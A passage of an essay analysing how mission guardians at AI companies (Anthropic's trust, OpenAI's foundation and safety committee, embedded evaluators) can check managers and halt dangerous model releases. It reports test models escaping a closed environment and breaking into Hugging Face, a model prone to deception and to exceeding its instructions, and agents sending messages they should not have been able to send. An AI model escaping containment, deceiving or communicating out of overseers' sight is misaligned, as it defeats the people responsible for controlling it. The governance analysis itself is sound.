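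Two failures among three companies are also a weak basis for generalizing. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about 20 years, longer than either OpenAI or Anthropic has existed, before it broke down in public.

The guardians' powers differ too. Ben & Jerry's directors could speak for the brand and block some uses of its name, but they could not choose the chief executive or direct the staff, so they could start a dispute with Unilever but had no means of winning it. Anthropic's trustees cannot cancel a contract or issue a statement for the company, but they elect a majority of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. A trustee with a political cause would have to persuade other trustees, find directors who shared it, and wait for those directors to act. Fried and Reiter themselves rate the risk at Anthropic as much lower than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's trustees may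 give weight to investors' interests.

Ben & Jerry's is a closer comparison when it comes to how a mission can expand. Its governing documents listed eleven priorities, such as sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone for cows, and its charter described the mission as nonpartisan. Fried and Reiter argue that taking a stand on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside these terms. Anthropic's mission, the long-term benefit of humanity, is much broader. Future trustees could use it to justify positions on war, elections or animal welfare that today's investors would not expect.

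The stakes differ even more. If Ben & Jerry's directors had done nothing, some customers would have kept buying its ice cream. If trustees do nothing while a company releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, investors could never make up for the victims' loss. A guardian who occasionally costs investors billions may therefore be worth having at an AI company but not at an ice-cream maker. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI could pose a major threat to humanity, and say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove.

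### The people who can enforce the trustees' duties

Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust, say its trustees have real obligations. They write that the trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so trustees must use their powers to combine profit with the mission and with the interests of people the company affects. Trustees must consider the views of the company's directors and chief executive when they appoint a new trustee. They serve one-year terms, so their fellow trustees can reassess them each year. The company and large, long-term shareholders can sue trustees for breaching their duties.

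The trustees therefore answer mainly to the people they are supposed to restrain. A parent who thinks they have ignored a danger to children cannot sue unless she and others hold enough stock. Any claim would also be hard to prove because the trust's purpose is so broad. A trustee could favor profit in every dispute, or safety in every dispute, and still say that she was combining the three interests.

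Anthropic's founders insulated the trustees from investors because, Morley and colleagues report, they thought laws and social norms did not yet constrain AI companies as they do the makers of other powerful technologies. The founders also believe that safety and commercial success go together, since a company can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales. If they are right, trustees and investors will seldom disagree, and insulation will cost investors little. Insulation matters when they do disagree. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

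Fried and Reiter doubt that the crises at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI would have happened under ordinary directors, who answer to people with money at stake. They are probably right, but ordinary directors would also be less likely to stop a profitable product that endangers outsiders. Fried and Reiter consider directors accountable if investors can replace them, even if those directors answer to no one else. A public benefit corporation's directors owe no duty to the people its charter promises to help, and those people have no vote.

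### The dilemma of overrides

A company that appoints guardians has to decide whether anyone can remove them. If nobody can, they may go wrong for years without being corrected. Unilever endured more than four years of lawsuits and bad publicity before Magnum changed the bylaws, and a court could still find that Magnum had no right to change them. Guardians who serve indefinitely and choose their own successors can also drift far from what the founders intended.

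Fried and Reiter expect a kill switch to work mainly by deterring directors from making sacrifices that most shareholders would consider unreasonable. They think that if humanity were truly in danger, few shareholders would strongly oppose a sacrifice, and those who did would hesitate to use the switch for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

This assumes that investors would recognize the danger. More likely they would see one alarming test result, experts who disagreed about it, and a competitor about to release a similar model. They would know what a delay would cost them, but not what it would prevent. A trustee who expected to lose her post might never push for the delay, and the public would never learn that she had considered it. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they accept that drawback.

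Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, has long been more worried about weak guardians. Fried and Reiter quote him as saying, soon after Altman's return, that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". They also cite a 2024 article in which he observed that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofit directors adequately. If he is right, giving investors an override weakens guardians who were already likely to give in to the profit motive.

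After Anthropic filed for its listing, Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, discussed with Tallarita what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit (*Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, 2026). Frazier presents the trustees as "financially disinterested". This protects them from the temptation to favor profit, but in Fried and Reiter's view it also means that they lose nothing if they are wrong.

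Much depends on who can use the override. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders each owned slightly less than 2% of the company. Fried and Reiter expected a listing to dilute these stakes, making it harder for the founders to block other investors from using the override. Instead, the listing gave the founders just over half of the general vote, so outside investors may now be unable to use the override without them. If so, the override protects investors much less than Fried and Reiter supposed, and it lets the founders put pressure on trustees who may one day need to oppose them.

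Founders and employees have some advantages over investors as holders of an override. They understand the technology better, and many joined because of the mission. OpenAI's employees forced out most of the company's board without a formal vote, so a staff override partly recognizes power they already have. But founders may be the people the guardian most needs to restrain, and employees own shares and work for managers the founders chose.

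A company can reduce the problem by separating the right to remove a guardian from the right to choose the next one. Fried and Reiter describe a version of this at OpenAI. The foundation alone appoints the for-profit company's directors, but holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of them in any twelve months. Investors can therefore dismiss a director they think has failed without being able to install one who will obey them. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak, since the foundation can immediately appoint someone with the same views. If votes follow shareholdings, Microsoft could also block a removal, because in October 2025 it owned more than a third of the shares outside the foundation. At Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, the owner forced out the old independent directors and the company then selected new ones.

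The strength of an override should also depend on which mistakes people can undo. Investors who lose a year's profits to an overcautious trustee can recover, while people harmed by a reckless release may not. That is a reason to make trustees hard to remove during a dispute but removable over a year or two, after those who want them gone have given public reasons.

### Who chose the trustees, and what they know

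Critics object that Anthropic's board, which included founders, picked the first trustees to supervise the company. Someone had to choose them, and only one of the original five remains. Turnover has been quick even among later trustees. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026 and had left by the time the company filed for its listing in October. Still, each new trustee was chosen by the company's original picks or by their successors.

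Self-appointment does not guarantee loyalty to the founders. The first independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had served on its board before the sale, and two decades later their successors were in open conflict with the owner. To answer objections to self-appointment, Anthropic could still let an outside body, such as a university or a scientific academy, nominate one or two trustees.

The trustees' apparent lack of experience in AI safety is harder to excuse, since the company's most important risks are technical. Morley and colleagues partly answer this concern by noting that trustees may request resources as well as information from the company, so they could ask for money to hire their own specialists. The company can refuse if the cost is clearly unreasonable and far exceeds the benefit. Advisers would help trustees interpret a test result, but the trustees would still need to know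 which results to ask for. If they failed to ask, it would be hard to hold them responsible, because a court would be reluctant to treat an honest failure to spot a technical problem as a breach of duty.

### Removal, lawsuits and disclosure

The people who serve in each mechanism face different checks.

| Who serves | Who can remove them | Who can sue them over their duties | What the public can learn |
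|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directors of a listed company | Usually a majority of the voting shares | Shareholders, usually on the company's behalf | Their background, pay and shareholdings, and when they leave |
| Members of an advisory ethics board | The company, within the limits of any contract | The company, if they break a contract | Whatever the company or their terms allow |
| Anthropic's trustees | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a one-year term; perhaps a supermajority of shareholders | The company and large, long-term shareholders | What Anthropic publishes about them |
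| The OpenAI Foundation's directors | A majority of their fellow directors | State attorneys general | The foundation's annual tax return, and the commitments it made to the attorneys general |

Members of the public cannot remove or sue any of these guardians merely because they neglected the mission. A public official can act on the public's behalf only at the OpenAI Foundation. Advisers face the weakest checks, but this matters less because they cannot force the company to do anything.

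Anthropic's trustees disclose much less than the directors they elect. A listed American company must tell shareholders if a director attended fewer than 75% of board meetings, and must report the circumstances if a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates. The trust need not make public filings, as loops noted before the listing, so a trustee could miss most meetings or resign in protest without the trust having to tell anyone outside it.

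Better disclosure would avoid much of the dilemma over removal, because it gives nobody a new way to dismiss a trustee. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement and a yearly report from the trustees on how often they met, which directors they had reviewed, and whether the company had refused any request for information. The report would not have to reveal customers' secrets or the details of a dangerous model.

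## Who can stop the release of a dangerous model

Trustees can take a year to decide whether a director is doing her job well, but they have only a few days to act if the company plans to release a dangerous model next week. Replacing directors is too slow for that, since even the Novo Nordisk Foundation's quick replacement of a board took weeks.

Managers also see the evidence first, because their staff choose the tests, run them and write up the results. A board can object to a skipped safety review only if it finds out about it. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer alleged that Sam Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. The court never ruled on this. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert witness on nonprofit governance, asked to assume the allegation was true, said a board could not accept such conduct.

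Companies usually leave release decisions to executives, who know the product and can act quickly but are also under the most pressure to launch. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a chief executive who has already promised delivery to customers and reserved computing power when the safety team asks for more testing. Someone else can stop that launch only if they have the authority to do so and hear about the problem in time.

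### OpenAI's power to halt

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or his designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the foundation's board rather than the company's, can overrule that decision. OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

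The memorandum from the 2025 recapitalization is more explicit. Under the text published by the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so it does not have to show that managers broke a rule. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal is meant to give the committee a "pretty active role".

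The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot join the company's board, but he can attend every meeting of the board and its committees. The company must send him whatever it regularly sends its directors, plus anything else they receive about safety. He can therefore follow the commercial argument for a launch without owing a duty to the shareholders who would profit from it.

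Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least one more foundation director did not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to have met that requirement about a month before the deadline. As an observer, he can question the company's directors but cannot vote. He has spent years researching AI safety, so he is more likely than most directors to notice a missing test.

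The best evidence that a mission guardian at an AI company has delayed a model's release is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions and requests for data had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers who criticized the recapitalization, called this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because they lost little by waiting.

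OpenAI's managers have also held back a model themselves. On September 28, 2026, the company announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns, and the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Tests had found it more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) praised the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Because the managers chose to hold the model back, the episode does not show what the committee would have done if they had wanted to release it.

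Power over releases is also little help when a model does harm before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that about 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it. The company took a week after the attack to realize its own models were responsible.

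The committee oversees development as well as release, so it could have intervened earlier. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told it about the warning signs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. But the memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonably needed, the foundation's board decides.

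The committee also lacks up-to-date written rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when a model is safe to release, but by September 2026 the company had not revised it since April 2025. The framework did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also had no safeguards for models in its most dangerous category, although OpenAI had already placed its Astra model in that category for hacking ability. The company had promised an update in August, after the Hugging Face incident.

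### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves the release decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who carries out the policy. Every three to six months, staff write a Risk Report on the company's models and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The two then decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. They don't have to share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) until they have approved the report.

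Anthropic may argue that it should proceed because other companies' models already create most of the danger, so its own would add little. If this argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the policy makes an exception and requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report. This gives the trustees a veto that their shares alone do not.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the exception more broadly, as covering decisions based "partly" on such an argument. The difference matters because someone has to judge how large a role the argument played. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets its terms, so an employee may decide whether the trustees get a say. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, although the trust elects most of the board.

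Anthropic added the exception when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its remaining commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. They apply only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if they have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

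Anthropic (2026) adds in its log of policy changes that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. Mowshowitz found a similar position in the prospectus, which he takes to mean that the company will not slow down on its own. Anthropic's argument has some force, but it could justify almost any release because there will nearly always be a rival with weaker safeguards. It would therefore be sensible to require the trustees' consent whenever managers rely on this argument, provided they admit that they are relying on it.

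Since April 2026 the trustees have also received regular briefings, and they can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers normally receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, then have 30 days to comment. Their findings may influence the next model but would arrive too late to stop a launch that is a week away.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL reported that when the company filed for its listing, the members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust had put on the board. Narasimhan heads a drugmaker, so he is used to regulators deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. According to Sharma, the prospectus says the committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. It also describes a team that checks each model for abilities that could help hackers, and warns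 that the company may delay a model or restrict access to it.

The prospectus leaves unclear who prevails if managers, the committee and the trustees disagree. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. Delaware law puts the directors in charge of the company, so they could decide anyway, but the scaling policy does not require managers to bring them every release beforehand. Sharma also asks who makes sure that managers get the approvals they need before a launch.

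The trustees' right to advance notice probably does not fill this gap. Before the listing, it covered steps such as giving a sufficiently capable model to someone else, as loops notes. An ordinary launch may not count, because most customers use Claude without receiving a copy of the model.

Outsiders can now read the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with its October prospectus. Sharma reports that the trustees, the company and the founders' company can enforce it. Other shareholders can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, 10% of the Class A stock would cost roughly $100 billion. Even then, the lawsuit would enforce the trust agreement and not the scaling policy, which is voluntary.

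### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 both companies gave outside evaluators a closer view of their work. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, said that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

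OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organizations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave; and Goodfire, which examines models' inner workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

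Without these evaluators, a trustee who doubted a test result would mostly have to ask the people who had produced it. An evaluator who has seen the same data can tell her if the test was flawed or if managers left out another test. This advice would be especially useful to Anthropic's trustees, whose published biographies show little experience in AI safety.

Much depends on whether evaluators can speak privately to the trustees or to Kolter before a launch. A public report may come too late. The safety organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident on August 26, five weeks after OpenAI disclosed it. Evaluators can also miss things. In May, OpenAI's own staff noticed that AI agents were exchanging messages they should not have been able to send, but did not understand what this meant. An outsider with a narrow assignment might never have seen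 those messages. The arrangements give evaluators access and a right to publish, but the companies still decide what to release.

### A hazard on Monday, a launch on Thursday

A hypothetical case shows how these powers would work under pressure. An AI company plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday, its testers find a way around the safety filter that lets a novice get serious help from the model with making a biological weapon. A reliable fix will take six weeks. A rival launched a similar model the previous Friday, and the company will miss its quarterly revenue target unless it launches its own. The chief executive wants to release the model on time, watch for misuse and fix the filter later.

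**An ordinary board.** Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has no separate mission guardian, so its directors are the only people above management who could stop a release. They would learn of the hazard when managers told them. Their duty of oversight requires a system for reporting serious dangers, but not a board meeting before each launch, and the next regular meeting might be a month away. At Alphabet, a warning from the AI laboratory would also have to pass up through a much larger company.

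If someone alerted the directors on Tuesday, they could meet by video on Wednesday, and a majority could order a delay. The chief executive would have to obey or risk his job. But the directors might agree with him, and a court would respect their decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest. If he kept the results from them, a director who heard a rumor could demand the records, but suing for them would take far longer than three days. The missed target would probably worry Alphabet's directors less than those of a company that sells only AI, because Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising.

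Members of an advisory ethics board would hear about the trick only if the company or an employee chose to tell them. They could object to the launch or resign, but they could not stop it or make the chief executive wait. Axon's chief executive announced his plan for drones in schools even though his advisers had pleaded with the company to hold back. Public pressure would also be hard to use, because the advisers may have promised confidentiality, and explaining the trick in public would help the people most likely to misuse it.

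The advisers could have done more a year earlier by persuading the company to adopt a rule against releasing any model with a known hole in its filter. An employee could then cite the rule on Monday without waiting for the advisers to meet.

**Anthropic's trust.** The testers would probably take the problem to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive on Monday. Anthropic promises in its policy to maintain or improve its existing protections against this kind of weapon, so the officer could refuse to approve the launch because the filter no longer meets that standard. The policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive disagrees, and he runs the company that employs the officer.

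If both approved the launch, the trustees might hear about it only afterwards. An employee could report a breach of the policy anonymously. The company must promptly tell the board if it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, but it might not finish investigating by Thursday.

The chief executive would need the trustees' approval if he defended his decision mainly by citing the rival's launch, but not if he argued that the filter was good enough. He might also point out that their veto applies to Risk Reports, which Anthropic does not write for every new model.

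Without a veto, the trustees' best option would be to call the directors they had elected. If all four of the trust's seats were filled, those directors could outvote the other three and order a delay within a day or two. If the directors refused, the trustees might remove one by Thursday, but they would be unlikely to find a replacement and get a new vote in time, so the threat of removal would have to influence the directors before the crisis began.

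The company could afford to wait. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, so a six-week delay would hurt the share price more than it would threaten the business. Sharma recommends that boards ask the chief financial officer what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Directors who had that figure would not have to rely on the chief executive's estimate on Wednesday night.

**OpenAI's foundation.** The Safety Advisory Group could assess the trick on Monday and send its recommendation to the chief executive on Tuesday. The Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases, so it should see the case before Thursday. It could halt the release after a single meeting, without replacing a director or going to court. Kolter might not need a formal vote, since requests for more data have delayed models before. Neither the rival's launch nor the revenue target would limit the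 committee's authority, and the company's directors would have to ignore shareholders' losses when making their decision.

If managers released the model anyway, they would violate the committee's approval right. The foundation could then dismiss the company's directors, and California's attorney general could take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. Both steps would come after the launch, so even the committee's approval right depends partly on managers obeying it.

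The committee's members might also hesitate. Apart from Kolter and Christiano, everyone on the foundation's board also sits on the company's board, so any other committee member would have heard the commercial case for launching too. If the advisory group's report left out the trick, the committee would have no reason to intervene unless an employee or an evaluator told Kolter.
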